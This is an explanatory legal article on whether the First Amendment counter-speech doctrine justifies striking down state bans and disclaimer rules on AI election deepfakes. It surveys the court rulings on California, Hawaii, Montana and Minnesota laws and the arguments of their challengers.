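# Counter-speech and election deepfakes: does "more speech" still answer realistic political fakes?

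## What counter-speech means and what state deepfake laws forbid

Counter-speech is speech that answers other speech, such as a candidate's denial, a newspaper's fact-check or a note attached to a misleading post. The counter-speech doctrine is the First Amendment principle that government should not suppress a falsehood if other speakers can answer it effectively. The doctrine grew out of a 1927 case about radical politics, and since 2024 federal judges have applied it to deepfakes of political candidates. A deepfake is a realistic video, image or audio recording, made or altered with AI or other digital tools, that depicts a person saying or doing something they did not say or do.

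Most American states now ban some election deepfakes or require labels on them. Federal judges have struck down the laws of California and Hawaii, in part because they thought true speech could answer the fakes without a ban. The dispute over those rulings is partly legal and partly about whether corrections reach voters soon enough, and persuade enough of them, when the falsehood is a recording that sounds real.

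### Brandeis's opinion and its condition

The best-known statement of the doctrine comes from the 1927 Supreme Court case *Whitney v. California*. Charlotte Anita Whitney had worked with the Communist Labor Party of America, and California had convicted her under its criminal syndicalism law, a type of statute aimed at groups that advocated political change through violence. The Court upheld the conviction and, according to the National Constitution Center, urged deference to the state legislature. Justice Louis Brandeis accepted the result but wrote a concurring opinion with reasoning far more protective of speakers.

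Brandeis argued that a danger from speech is "clear and present" only if the harm may arrive before people have had a chance to debate the matter properly. "If there be time to expose through discussion the falsehood and fallacies", he wrote, the remedy "is more speech, not enforced silence". In the passage, which Milestone Documents' *Whitney v. California* reproduces, he allows the state to silence speech only in an emergency.

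Brandeis's concurrence did not bind later courts, but the Supreme Court eventually overturned the majority's decision, as the Free Speech Center's *Whitney v. California (1927)* notes. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Court adopted a rule close to his, under which government generally may not restrict speech unless it is directed to immediate lawless action and likely to cause it. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a plurality of the Court refused to treat false statements as a general category outside the First Amendment.

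Brandeis preferred more speech only where there was time for it. He largely took it on trust that discussion would succeed, writing of "confidence in the power of free and fearless reasoning", and did not make success a condition. He was writing about political doctrines, which listeners can weigh against rival doctrines, not about forged recordings. His opinion is the source of the idea behind the recent rulings against deepfake laws. It also contains an exception that a state could invoke to defend those laws, for a fake that appears too late for anyone to answer it before the vote.

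### From the doctrine to a legal test

Modern courts usually consider counter-speech as one step in a longer analysis. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii went through every step in its *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which struck down Hawaii's deepfake law, Act 191. The challengers were The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Dawn O'Brien, who posts about politics on social media.

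A judge first asks whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its topic or message. A statute that covers altered recordings of candidates but not of film stars is content-based, whatever the legislature's motives. A viewpoint-based law also favours one side of the topic. Montana, for example, required disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). California's AB 2839 covered deceptive media "likely to harm" a candidate's electoral prospects, as quoted in the challengers' *Memorandum in support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), so a fake likely to help the same candidate did not fit that description. Hawaii's law covered both helpful and harmful fakes, but the judge there observed that no candidate sues over a fake that wins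 them votes, so enforcement would probably be one-sided anyway.

Most content-based laws must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and narrow tailoring. A compelling interest is a purpose important enough to justify limiting speech, and a narrowly tailored law restricts no more speech than that purpose requires. A statute meant to stop lies about polling hours, for example, would fail if it banned every altered picture of a polling station. The court agreed that Hawaii had a compelling interest in the integrity of its elections but found that Act 191 was not narrowly tailored. Some false speech, such as defamation and fraud, falls outside this protection, and states may punish it. The court distinguished Act 191 from defamation and fraud laws because those laws typically require proof of actual harm.

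To decide whether a law is narrowly tailored, courts look for a less restrictive alternative, which is another way to serve the state's purpose that burdens less speech. The Supreme Court's rule is that if one would work, "the legislature must use that alternative". The Hawaii court considered several alternatives, including public education on how to spot fakes and the state's existing laws on defamation and election fraud.

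Counter-speech burdens less speech than a ban because it silences nobody. If it would also serve the state's purpose, it counts as a less restrictive alternative, and the ban fails strict scrutiny. A federal judge in California reasoned this way in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), calling counter speech "a less restrictive alternative to prohibiting videos" like the plaintiff's. The Hawaii judge heard experts disagree about whether counter-speech can catch up with deepfakes, but still concluded that targeted counter-speech appeared viable.

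This inference differs slightly from Brandeis's argument. His condition concerned time, whereas the tailoring test concerns whether the alternative would be effective. Suppose that a correction appears within an hour but changes almost nobody's mind. Brandeis would have left the matter to discussion, because there was time to expose the falsehood. Yet a state could fairly say that the correction had not protected its voters and so did not count as an alternative. Much of the argument over deepfake laws depends on evidence about what corrections achieve, evidence that *Whitney* did not require.

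Challengers can attack a law as a whole, which lawyers call a facial challenge, or attack its use against a particular speaker, which they call an as-applied challenge. O'Brien, who wanted to post AI-generated images of Hawaii's governor holding signs with slogans such as "Free speech is cancelled", did both. She argued that Hawaii could not enforce Act 191 against anyone and that it could not punish her for those images. A facial challenge is normally harder to win, because the court must compare the law's permissible and impermissible uses and may strike down the whole law only if the impermissible ones substantially outweigh the rest. The state's lawyers weakened their side of that comparison by conceding that Act 191 extended to a direct message seen by one person. O'Brien and The Babylon Bee won on both claims.

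### How many states have such laws

The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with election deepfake laws in June 2026, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). California and Texas passed their first in 2019, and most of the others followed in 2024 or later. By August 7, 29 of the laws were in effect and two, those of California and Hawaii, were under permanent injunctions, according to the Conference's figures reported in Axios's *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026), an opinion article from the day of the November midterms, still gave the total as 31.

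Other trackers define the category differently. Ryan (2026), in *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*, reported a Ballotpedia count of 33 states that had enacted laws on political deepfakes by the end of July, and noted that the laws in Massachusetts and Hawaii were no longer in effect. The August figure of 29 also predates a September ruling in which a federal judge barred Montana from enforcing its law against a former legislator and a political action committee (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, 2026). Congress has set no national standard for election deepfakes.

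### Bans, disclaimers and platform duties

Three of the 31 states, Maryland, Minnesota and Texas, ban certain election deepfakes even when they are labeled as fake. The Minnesota and Texas bans apply only for a set number of days before an election, while Maryland's applies all year.

The other 28 states require a disclaimer. Louisiana allows certain ads that falsely depict candidates to run if they carry a clear warning about the use of AI, though its rule doesn't cover candidates for federal office. Colorado and Utah also require details such as who created the deepfake, when, and how they edited it. A disclaimer is a form of compelled speech, meaning words that the law makes a speaker add, and the Hawaii court treated it as a content-based rule in its own right. By early September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project had found at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI, about seven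 in ten of them with no AI disclosure, according to the Kansas Press Association article. That tally includes ads that use AI without impersonating anyone, so it does not measure how many ads broke a law.

Bans and disclaimer rules are less distinct in a statute's text than they sound. Act 191 prohibited "materially deceptive media" but exempted anything with a suitable disclaimer. For a video, that meant text on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. The law therefore banned such media only when the speaker left out the disclaimer, though including it may spoil a satirist's joke.

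State election deepfake laws typically exempt platforms, so California's AB 2655 was unusual. It required social media platforms to block political deepfakes, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. In its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post, overrides that requirement.

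### The features that vary

Among states whose election deepfake laws apply only for a set period before an election, MultiState found 90 days to be the most common window. Texas uses 30 days, and Montana uses 60 for certain elections. In January 2026, when 28 states had election deepfake laws, Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present* recorded a window of this kind in more than half of them. Brandeis's condition, that there be time to answer, is hardest to meet just before an election. A short window limits the law to those weeks, while a year-round ban also covers fakes that opponents would have months to expose.

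State deepfake laws differ in the state of mind they require. Minnesota's ban applies to people who intend to injure a candidate or influence an election, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. Maryland requires that a person act knowingly or recklessly and with an aim such as influencing someone's vote. Some states even penalise a distributor who should have known that the content was fabricated, which could cover a careless user who shares a fake in good faith.

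Maryland's law requires actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition, but does not define that harm. Hawaii's Act 191 required only that someone recklessly disregarded a risk of damaging a candidate's reputation or prospects, or of changing how people voted. The Hawaii court called such a risk speculative.

In most states the candidate in the deepfake can sue whoever paid for the ad, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Only the state can enforce Maryland's law. California allowed anyone to sue, and Hawaii let organisations sue if they represented voters who were likely to be deceived. Penalties range from small fines to prison terms of up to two years in Louisiana and five in Maryland.

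Many statutes expressly exempt satire. Others cover only media that would convince a reasonable person that the events took place. This realism test protects satire less than it seems to. Act 191 contained such a test, and the state argued that nobody could reasonably believe self-described parody. The court was not persuaded, because readers had mistaken The Babylon Bee's headlines for real news.

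### An invented case

The *Tracker*, a list of state bills from the advocacy group Public Citizen, warns that a deepfake could appear days or hours before an election, with no time to debunk it. In an invented example, an anonymous account posts a fabricated recording at 8 a.m. on the Monday before an election. In the recording, a candidate for governor seems to admit taking a bribe. Polls close 36 hours later, at 8 p.m. on Tuesday, and 400,000 people would hear the recording by then if nobody corrected it.

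Maryland's ban covers audio, so a prosecutor there could charge the person responsible, but would first have to identify that person and then prove intent and harm. A conviction would come long after the votes were counted. A typical disclaimer law would allow the same recording if it carried a label, but someone trying to deceive voters has every reason to leave the label off. A platform duty could work faster if the platform could tell the recording was fake. Counter-speech would also have to work within the same 36 hours. The candidate can deny the recording within minutes of learning about it, and reporters can start checking it that morning, but neither helps if a listener votes before hearing the correction or still believes the recording after hearing it.

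## How federal courts have ruled on four states' laws

Challengers to state election deepfake laws have won final judgments in federal court in California and Hawaii and a temporary order in Montana. In Minnesota, a federal appeals court refused to suspend the state's ban, so prosecutors can still enforce it.

In each case the challengers asked for an injunction, which in these cases is a court order forbidding officials to enforce the law. A judge may grant a preliminary injunction early in a case if the challenger will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. A judge may grant a permanent injunction at the end of the case, after deciding that the law is invalid. The California and Hawaii judges reached that decision without a trial, through summary judgment, which is available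 when the parties do not genuinely dispute any important fact.

### California: AB 2839

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) traces AB 2839 to a video. On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts political humour as "Mr. Reagan", published "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY" on X and YouTube. He had altered the audio of a Harris campaign ad so that an imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared the video the same day, and his post drew over 100 million views. Governor Gavin Newsom responded on X that manipulating a voice in such an ad "should be illegal". On September 17 he signed AB 2839 and AB 2655, the law on platforms, and Kohls sued that day.

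Under AB 2839, nobody could "with malice, knowingly distribute" an election communication containing "materially deceptive content", meaning content that was digitally created or altered and that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. A fake of a candidate also had to be "reasonably likely to harm" the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Other clauses covered fakes of elected officials, election officials and voting equipment that were likely to undermine confidence in the result. The ban began 120 days before an election and, except for fakes of candidates, continued for 60 days afterwards. Anyone who received such content could seek damages, even from a person who had only republished it. Satirists could escape liability by adding a label in type at least as large as any other text on screen.

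Judge John Mendez issued a preliminary injunction against California's AB 2839 on October 2, 2024. The state had defended the law as a restriction on knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm, a kind of lie that *Alvarez* left states some room to punish. Mendez replied that the harms recognised in *Alvarez*, such as invasion of privacy, did not include damage to "electoral integrity". He also thought the law could cover far more than forged recordings of candidates. For instance, an AI-generated estimate of voter turnout might count as false content that undermines confidence in an election.

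Mendez went further and wrote that the First Amendment protects even deliberate lies about the government, citing *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). *Sullivan* gives a forged confession less protection than his wording suggests. It bars suits for libel of the government itself, but it lets an individual official recover damages for a defamatory statement the speaker knew was false.

The order also quotes Brandeis's sentence about more speech, including the words "if there be time". Mendez did not discuss whether there would be time to answer a fake in the last days of a campaign. He had little need to, because the 120-day window includes months in which there would be enough time. He called most of the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel" and barred the state from enforcing it against anyone. He left in place only a rule requiring audio recordings to include a spoken disclosure at the beginning,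 at the end and every two minutes in between.

The Babylon Bee and another online humorist, Kelly Chang Rickert, then joined the case. Mendez issued his final decision on August 29, 2025, in *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). He found that AB 2839 discriminated by content, because it singled out speech about candidates, officials and voting. It also discriminated by viewpoint, because it did not restrict fakes that helped a candidate or raised confidence in a result. Finally, he found that it discriminated by speaker, meaning that it treated people differently according to who they were. Candidates could post labeled fakes of themselves, and broadcasters and websites did not have to pay damages, while other speakers faced stricter rules.

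Because Mendez found AB 2839 to be viewpoint-based, the plaintiffs did not have to show that it covered more protected satire than malicious forgery. California wanted the court to compare the law's valid and invalid uses, a test that normally makes a facial challenge hard to win. Mendez instead held that a viewpoint-based law is invalid in every application, relying on *Iancu v. Brunetti*, a 2019 Supreme Court trademark decision. He accepted that the state could lawfully punish some of the forgeries as defamation or fraud, but said this was only because the statute's scope was "so elastic". He added that the statute's invalid uses would regularly outweigh its valid ones in any case, much as he had found in 2024. A legislature could at least avoid the automatic rule by covering both flattering and damaging fakes.

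Applying strict scrutiny, Mendez agreed that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections. He mentioned the robocalls that imitated President Biden before the 2024 New Hampshire primary and told voters to stay away from the polls. But he held that the law was not narrowly tailored, because the experts disagreed about whether counter-speech could keep up with deepfakes and the state had not shown that less restrictive measures would fail. He also suggested narrower statutes, including one limited to false statements about the time, place or manner of voting.

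Mendez also found AB 2839 too vague. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a law so unclear that people cannot tell what it prohibits, and courts apply that rule more strictly to laws on speech. Mendez thought nobody could reliably predict what was "reasonably likely to harm" a candidate's electoral prospects. For example, a satirist's AI video of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and repel other voters, so whether it harms her depends on who sees it. When asked at the hearing whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video, the state's lawyer took no position, even though that video had prompted the law.

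California also asked the court to sever the defective parts of the statute and keep the rest. It proposed dropping the size requirement for satire labels, which would have made the label in Kohls's case fill the screen. Mendez refused because satirists would still have to label their jokes, while people who made serious fakes to deceive voters would not have to label them. He struck down all of AB 2839. That included the audio rule he had spared in 2024, which he rejected because it applied only to candidates who portrayed themselves.

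The final order was much narrower than Mendez's reasoning. It bars the attorney general and the secretary of state from enforcing AB 2839 "against the named Plaintiffs", who are two people and one company. The 2024 order had no such limit. Two months before the final order, in *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court had restricted injunctions that protect people outside a lawsuit, though Mendez did not cite the case. The National Conference of State Legislatures counts AB 2839 among the laws under permanent injunction, but the injunction does not protect other Californians who want to post similar videos, though they can quote Mendez's opinion. The order also does not bind the private recipients whom AB 2839 allowed to sue.

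### Hawaii: Act 191

Hawaii's Act 191 was neutral between helpful and harmful fakes, at least in its text. From February of each election year until the general election, it forbade anyone to "recklessly distribute" materially deceptive media while recklessly ignoring "the risk of harming" a candidate's reputation or chances, or of changing how people voted. A first offence was normally a petty misdemeanour, but an offence committed with intent to cause violence or bodily harm was a felony. The person depicted could also sue for damages.

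The media had to be an "advertisement", which the statute defined as almost any communication that identified a candidate or ballot question and took a side, except "sundry items such as bumper stickers". Even an unpaid post on a personal account could therefore qualify.

The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien sued in June 2025. The Bee, a national publication with about ten thousand monthly users in Hawaii, planned to satirize the state's politicians as it had already satirized national ones. O'Brien had about 7,500 followers on Facebook and 2,700 on Instagram. Besides the pictures of Governor Josh Green holding signs, she wanted to post an AI-generated image of President Trump endorsing him. She acknowledged that she was at least reckless about the risk that her posts would persuade people not to vote for Green, which came close to admitting in advance that she would violate the law.

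The state had not charged either of them. Speakers can challenge a law before they break it, but to have standing, meaning a real injury at stake, they must show a credible threat of enforcement. Hawaii's lawyers argued that Act 191 did not cover satire, and that O'Brien faced no threat because she had said she would not post. Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii rejected both arguments. Officials had never promised not to prosecute, and Park treated O'Brien's decision not to post as the injury. Organisations representing voters could also seek an injunction by showing only that deception was likely, which increased the number of parties who might take a satirist to court.

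The words "risk of harming" counted heavily against the state. A prosecutor had to show only that the speaker had recklessly ignored a risk, not that the fake had lost a candidate a single vote or probably would. Act 191 set no minimum size for that risk. Speakers would have to estimate the electoral effect of each post beforehand, and officials would later make their own estimate. Park held that this standard made the law unconstitutionally vague, because speakers could not tell which posts were lawful and officials could enforce it to suit their politics. The clause on changing votes added to the difficulty because most campaign speech aims to change votes, so almost any effective fake would carry that risk.

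Park also found Act 191 overbroad, meaning that it covered too much protected speech compared with the speech a state may punish. The law defined "distribute" as "to convey information by any means", so the state's lawyer had to concede that it covered private messages. Park pointed out that the only recipient of such a message might not even vote in Hawaii. The law also covered media made with "digital technology" but did not define that term, so a trivial edit to a photograph could count.

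In his final decision, Mendez compared AB 2839's valid and invalid uses only briefly because he held that a viewpoint-based law fails regardless of the balance. Hawaii got no better result than California, but Park made the comparison more fully. Act 191 was not viewpoint-based on its face, and she was unsure whether the *Iancu* rule extended to laws that discriminate only by content and speaker.

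The legislative record did not show whether lawmakers had considered less restrictive measures or looked at any deepfake that had actually affected an election. Park still accepted that the state had a compelling interest, based on its experts' evidence that deepfakes can confuse voters. But the state weakened its argument that Act 191 was narrowly tailored by conceding that much of what the law restricted would also be unprotected defamation. The state argued that this overlap showed the law had a legitimate reach. Park concluded that Hawaii could already use its defamation law against those fakes, and faulted the state for offering no evidence that existing laws were inadequate.

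Park ruled on January 30, 2026, three days before the restrictions were due to resume for that year's elections. The order permanently bars the attorney general, the Campaign Spending Commission and Honolulu's prosecutor from enforcing Act 191, and it does not expressly limit the protection to The Bee and O'Brien. The state settled the case without appealing.

### Montana: a committee's mailers

Montana's 2025 law defines a deepfake as AI-generated or synthetic content that depicts someone doing or saying something they did not do or say, or that gives a fundamentally different impression from the original recording. The maker must have intended to "injure the reputation of the candidate or party or otherwise deceive a voter", as the challengers' lawyers quote it (Monforton and Schulman (2026), in *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). Within 60 days of the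 start of voting, a sponsor may use such content only with a state-written disclaimer. The law exempts news media, other platforms that publish ads, and satire or parody, but it does not define satire.

A sponsor breaks Montana's law if he or she "knew or should have known" that the content was a deepfake (Ibrahim, 2026, *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*). As Monforton and Schulman argued to the court, this is easier for the state to prove than the knowledge and malice required in California or the recklessness required in Hawaii. An injured candidate can sue for up to $10,000 without proving any loss. Candidates can also complain to the Commissioner of Political Practices, the state's campaign regulator, and a complaint can lead to civil penalties and eventually to a felony prosecution.

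The plaintiffs were Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, and Accountability in State Government, a political committee that has him as treasurer. Their mailers used doctored photographs to criticise candidates' voting records. Two showed candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun pins, to comment on bills the candidates had supported. A third showed a candidate gripping a petrol pump that spouted dollar bills, with the price shown as an "Arm" and a "Leg", after a vote to raise the fuel tax. Three candidates filed complaints. One of them, Republican state representative Jennifer Carlson, said the committee had made the mailer about her to injure her reputation or deceive voters.

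The commissioner, Christopher Gallus, wrote to the committee at the end of April 2026 that he was investigating, and the plaintiffs sued in May. On August 20, the day before the judge was to hear arguments, Gallus declared the mailers "humorous or outlandish" enough to be satire. In *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*, the plaintiffs' lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute accused the state of trying to avoid a ruling. The satire exemption eventually protected Bartel, but by then the investigation had lasted almost four months and the primary was over.

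Judge Susan Watters let the case continue even though Gallus was dismissing the complaints, and on September 16 she granted a preliminary injunction. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, an online case summary by the lawyer Pamela Chestek, Watters found the law content-based and viewpoint-based. She accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections but held that the law was not narrowly tailored to it. The viewpoint finding appears to rest on the law's reference to injuring a candidate's reputation. The alternative wording, "or otherwise deceive a voter", could also cover a flattering fake, so Montana's text was less one-sided than California's.

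Watters ruled only on whether the plaintiffs would probably win. Citing *Trump v. CASA*, she limited the relief to Bartel and his committee. Lutey reported that they could run their AI-generated ads in the general election. Any other Montana committee that sent out the same pictures without a disclaimer still risked a complaint.

### Minnesota: section 609.771

Minnesota's ban has been in force since 2023, and the legislature amended it in 2024. Under section 609.771 of the state's criminal code, a person violates the ban if they spread a deepfake knowing that it is one, or with reckless disregard for whether it is. They must also lack the consent of the person depicted and intend to injure a candidate or influence an election. The ban covers set periods before party conventions and elections, and labelling the deepfake is not a defence.

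Kohls sued here too, with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative. In January 2025 the federal district court held that Kohls lacked standing. He had marked his videos as parody, and the court thought no reasonable viewer would take them for real, so the statute did not even arguably cover them. But Mendez found that California's law did cover Kohls's videos, partly because California itself had said that a voter might believe the Harris video. The two states' lawyers had described much the same work in opposite ways. If a parody can fool people, as California said, a ban on convincing fakes also bans that parody. Minnesota's position leaves the parodist without standing, so the court never decides whether the ban is constitutional.

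On February 9, 2026, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, upheld the denial of Franson's request for a preliminary injunction because she had waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for one. Chief Judge Steven Colloton wrote that the delay undercut the "sense of urgency" such a request normally carries, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). A preliminary injunction exists to prevent harm that cannot wait for the end of a case, and a plaintiff who has lived with a law for over a year will struggle to show such harm.

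Franson's lawyer, Adam Schulman, had argued in October 2025 that the threat of enforcement was immediate despite the state's assurances, according to a press notice, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Bloomberg Law* (2025). The appeals court agreed in part. It held that Franson has standing, as reported in Law360's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026), so her suit could go ahead, but it rejected her request for early relief. The decision does not settle whether section 609.771 is narrowly tailored or whether counter-speech would be enough without it.

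X Corp., which runs X, filed a separate suit against Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, in April 2025. It argues that section 609.771 violates the First Amendment and conflicts with Section 230. The court in *X Corp. v. Ellison* had not ruled on the First Amendment claim by mid-July 2026, when Monforton and Schulman counted only two courts, one in California and one in Hawaii, that had decided such a claim against a political deepfake law. The suit had not stopped enforcement by August, when the National Conference of State Legislatures listed only California's and Hawaii's laws as blocked.

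### Final, provisional and undecided

Hawaii's case is over. In California, the trial court entered a final judgment, which Monforton and Schulman relied on in July 2026 without citing any appellate decision on it. The Montana order is provisional, and Watters could still uphold the law after hearing the whole case. In Minnesota, no court has decided whether the ban is constitutional.

District judges made all three decisions against the laws, so other judges, including those in Texas and Maryland, don't have to follow them. Mendez's opinion did persuade Park, who borrowed its reasoning and some of its sentences. The only appellate ruling, from the Eighth Circuit, concerned Franson's delay.

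The speech in these cases also came from a narrow range of people. Most of the plaintiffs were satirists, and Bartel's committee made crude political alterations. Some of their work looked or sounded real. Park thought O'Brien's images looked "remarkably like" Green, and California said Kohls's imitation of Harris's voice might fool voters. Even Bartel's lawyers called his mailers "realistic", although Gallus found them outlandish. A photograph of a legislator with a pride flag could pass as genuine. But the plaintiffs defended jokes, criticism and visual metaphors, and none of them claimed a right to make voters believe that a forgery was real.

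That pattern will probably continue because of how these suits begin. A person who wants to challenge a law before breaking it must come forward, describe the planned speech and admit that it is false. Satirists lose little by doing this. The anonymous author of a forged bribery confession would ruin the plan by announcing it, and so will probably reach a court only as a defendant, if investigators ever identify the author.

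The California and Hawaii judges nevertheless struck down the laws as a whole, including their application to forgeries of that kind. Neither judge had to decide whether a state could punish people for forgeries like the bribery recording under a law that covered nothing else, or whether the candidate's denial would have reached enough voters in 36 hours.

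## The view that more speech remains the remedy

The lawyers who brought these cases, and several scholars who welcomed the rulings, think courts need no new rule for deepfakes. The scholars include Eugene Volokh and Jeff Kosseff, who have written on when the First Amendment protects lies, and Clay Calvert, who comments on free speech for the American Enterprise Institute. Their argument has five premises. A false statement keeps its constitutional protection unless something else is also wrong with it. Nobody should trust officials or rival candidates to judge whether political speech is true. A new medium does not change the rule. Satire works through realistic imitation, so a ban on realistic fakes catches satirists. And answering a fake restricts liberty less than banning it would.

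### Falsity alone

The premise about falsity comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). At a public meeting in 2007, Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed to hold the Congressional Medal of Honor. The Stolen Valor Act made that lie a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. The federal government argued that false statements have no value in themselves, so the Constitution protects them only where punishing them would deter people from saying true things.

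Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of the nine justices, disagreed. The Court's earlier opinions calling false statements worthless involved defamation, fraud or some other legally recognised harm. Alvarez had apparently lied to win respect, not money or a job. If the government could punish him for that, Kennedy wrote, it could compile "a list of subjects about which false statements are punishable", and he saw no principle that would limit the list. Two more justices voted to strike down the Act under a more flexible test.

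The Eighth Circuit's *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014) applied the point to election law. Minnesota had made it a crime to lie, knowingly or recklessly, about the effect of a ballot question in paid advertising or campaign material. Groups that opposed school-funding measures sued. The court applied strict scrutiny because campaign speech is at the core of the First Amendment, and it held that the law failed that test. When the same court first called for strict scrutiny of the law in 2011, The Volokh Conspiracy's blog post *Eighth Circuit Holds That Even Lies Are Constitutionally Protected* described the test as "almost always fatal".

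The 2014 decision binds federal trial judges in Minnesota, where Franson's lawyers now cite it against the state's deepfake ban. Courts elsewhere may consider it but don't have to follow it. The Supreme Court declined to review it in March 2015, according to SCOTUSblog's *Arneson v. 281 Care Committee* (2015), and so did not decide how far the First Amendment protects lies designed to deceive voters.

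Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting from the U.S. Supreme Court's judgment in *Alvarez*, raised a difficulty for this view. He noted that Alvarez's own lawyer, when asked what truthful speech the Act might deter, had conceded that there was none. A law aimed only at people who knowingly pass off forged recordings as genuine might deter just as little truthful speech. Roberts (2013), in *First Amendment and Falsehoods in Campaigns*, inferred from the early Minnesota ruling that campaigners on ballot questions may "blatantly lie", whatever the consequences for the election.

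In his reply, Kennedy focused more on how broad the government's power would be than on whether the lie had value. The Stolen Valor Act would have covered even a boast whispered at home. He also allowed for narrower laws, including those against perjury, fraud and impersonating government officers. Jacob Mchangama, who directs the think tank The Future of Free Speech, made a similar qualification when he told Fernandez that the First Amendment protects "even (most) false political speech".

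*Alvarez* requires a state to justify a deepfake law, but a state might still be able to do so. A forged recording also differs from a boast about a medal because it attributes words to someone who never said them. That makes it more like the defamation and impersonation that Kennedy was willing to let governments punish.

### Who would decide

The challengers' distrust of government has a long history. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment Against AB 2839* (2025), Alliance Defending Freedom and the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute compared California's law to the Sedition Act of 1798, which John Adams's Federalists passed to prohibit false speech about the government. They also pointed out that an early version of AB 2839 had exempted satire. The state senate removed the exemption after Governor Newsom condemned the Harris video.

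Under 2024 amendments that passed largely on party lines, a Minnesota candidate who violates the state's deepfake ban forfeits the election and can never again run for state or local office, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2024). The law also lets a speaker's political opponents seek a court order against the speech. Franson, a sitting legislator, could therefore lose her political career for sharing one of Kohls's videos, in a case that began with a rival's complaint.

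Ohio's experience is the best support for this worry. In 2010 the anti-abortion group Susan B. Anthony List accused Congressman Steven Driehaus of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion" because he had voted for the Affordable Care Act. Driehaus complained to the Ohio Elections Commission under a law against false statements about candidates, and a panel found probable cause that the group had broken it. He withdrew the complaint after losing his seat, so the group had an official finding against it during the campaign and never got a final decision.

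In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016), the Sixth Circuit struck down Ohio's law against false campaign statements. The judges accepted that the state had a compelling interest in honest elections but found the law poorly suited to protecting it. The law covered even trivial lies, such as one about a candidate's shoe size, and did not screen out frivolous complaints before a hearing. It also did not guarantee a ruling before the vote, although a preliminary finding could damage the accused speaker immediately. Ohio's own attorney general had told the Supreme Court that some complainants timed their filings to cause the most disruption and never had to prove that anything was false. The Eighth Circuit had already concluded that Minnesota's similar law "tends to perpetuate the very fraud it is allegedly designed to prohibit".

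These cases also weaken the complaint that counter-speech comes too late, because a court's judgment usually comes even later. A ban could still help before the vote by deterring forgers who expect to be caught.

A defender of deepfake laws can reply that it is easier to judge whether a recording is forged than whether a political claim is true. The claim that a vote for the Affordable Care Act was a vote for abortion funding is partly a matter of opinion, but whether a candidate spoke the words on a recording is a question of fact, and courts decide comparable questions in defamation and fraud cases.

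The challengers answer that the statutes require much more than that of officials. Minnesota's covers a fake only if its production was "substantially dependent upon technical means". The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute asked whether that includes a speech stitched together from words the candidate said on different occasions, or a clip run through a simple phone filter. Officials must also decide whether a reasonable person would believe the result. This argument works well against vague laws that rivals can invoke with a complaint, but much less well against a statute that requires a public prosecutor to prove an outright forgery in court.

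### An old rule for a new medium

Quoting a Supreme Court case about video games, Judge Mendez wrote in his 2024 order that the "basic principles" of free speech do not vary when technology changes. Lyons (2025), in *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*, agreed that those principles are flexible enough for AI, as they were for earlier disruptive technologies. Journalism professors Daxton Stewart and Jeremy Littau took much the same position in Techdirt's *The First Amendment Gives You The Right To Lie, Even With AI*. They read *Alvarez* as protecting a speaker's right to lie unless the lie causes some other legally recognised harm.

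In the Montana case, Monforton and Schulman cited a state representative's suggestion that a deepfake is no different in kind from a real photograph printed beside a made-up story. A sponsor of Minnesota's law suggested that its ban would not cover misleading edits to a real speech, because the footage shows a speech the person did give. Yet removing the word "not" from a candidate's sentence can deceive voters as thoroughly as generating the sentence with AI.

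The obvious objection is that people treat a recording as evidence, not just as someone's claim. A voter who hears a candidate admit to taking a bribe has less reason to ask who is making the accusation, and why, than one who only reads that it happened.

The challengers respond that legislators assumed this danger without documenting it. Representative Stephenson, who sponsored Minnesota's bill in 2023, acknowledged that no consequential political deepfake had appeared in the state and called the bill "prophylactic". In January 2025 the sponsor of Montana's bill said she had not heard of deepfakes being used there. The criticism of those legislatures is fair, but a state could address it by collecting evidence, and later incidents may supply that evidence.

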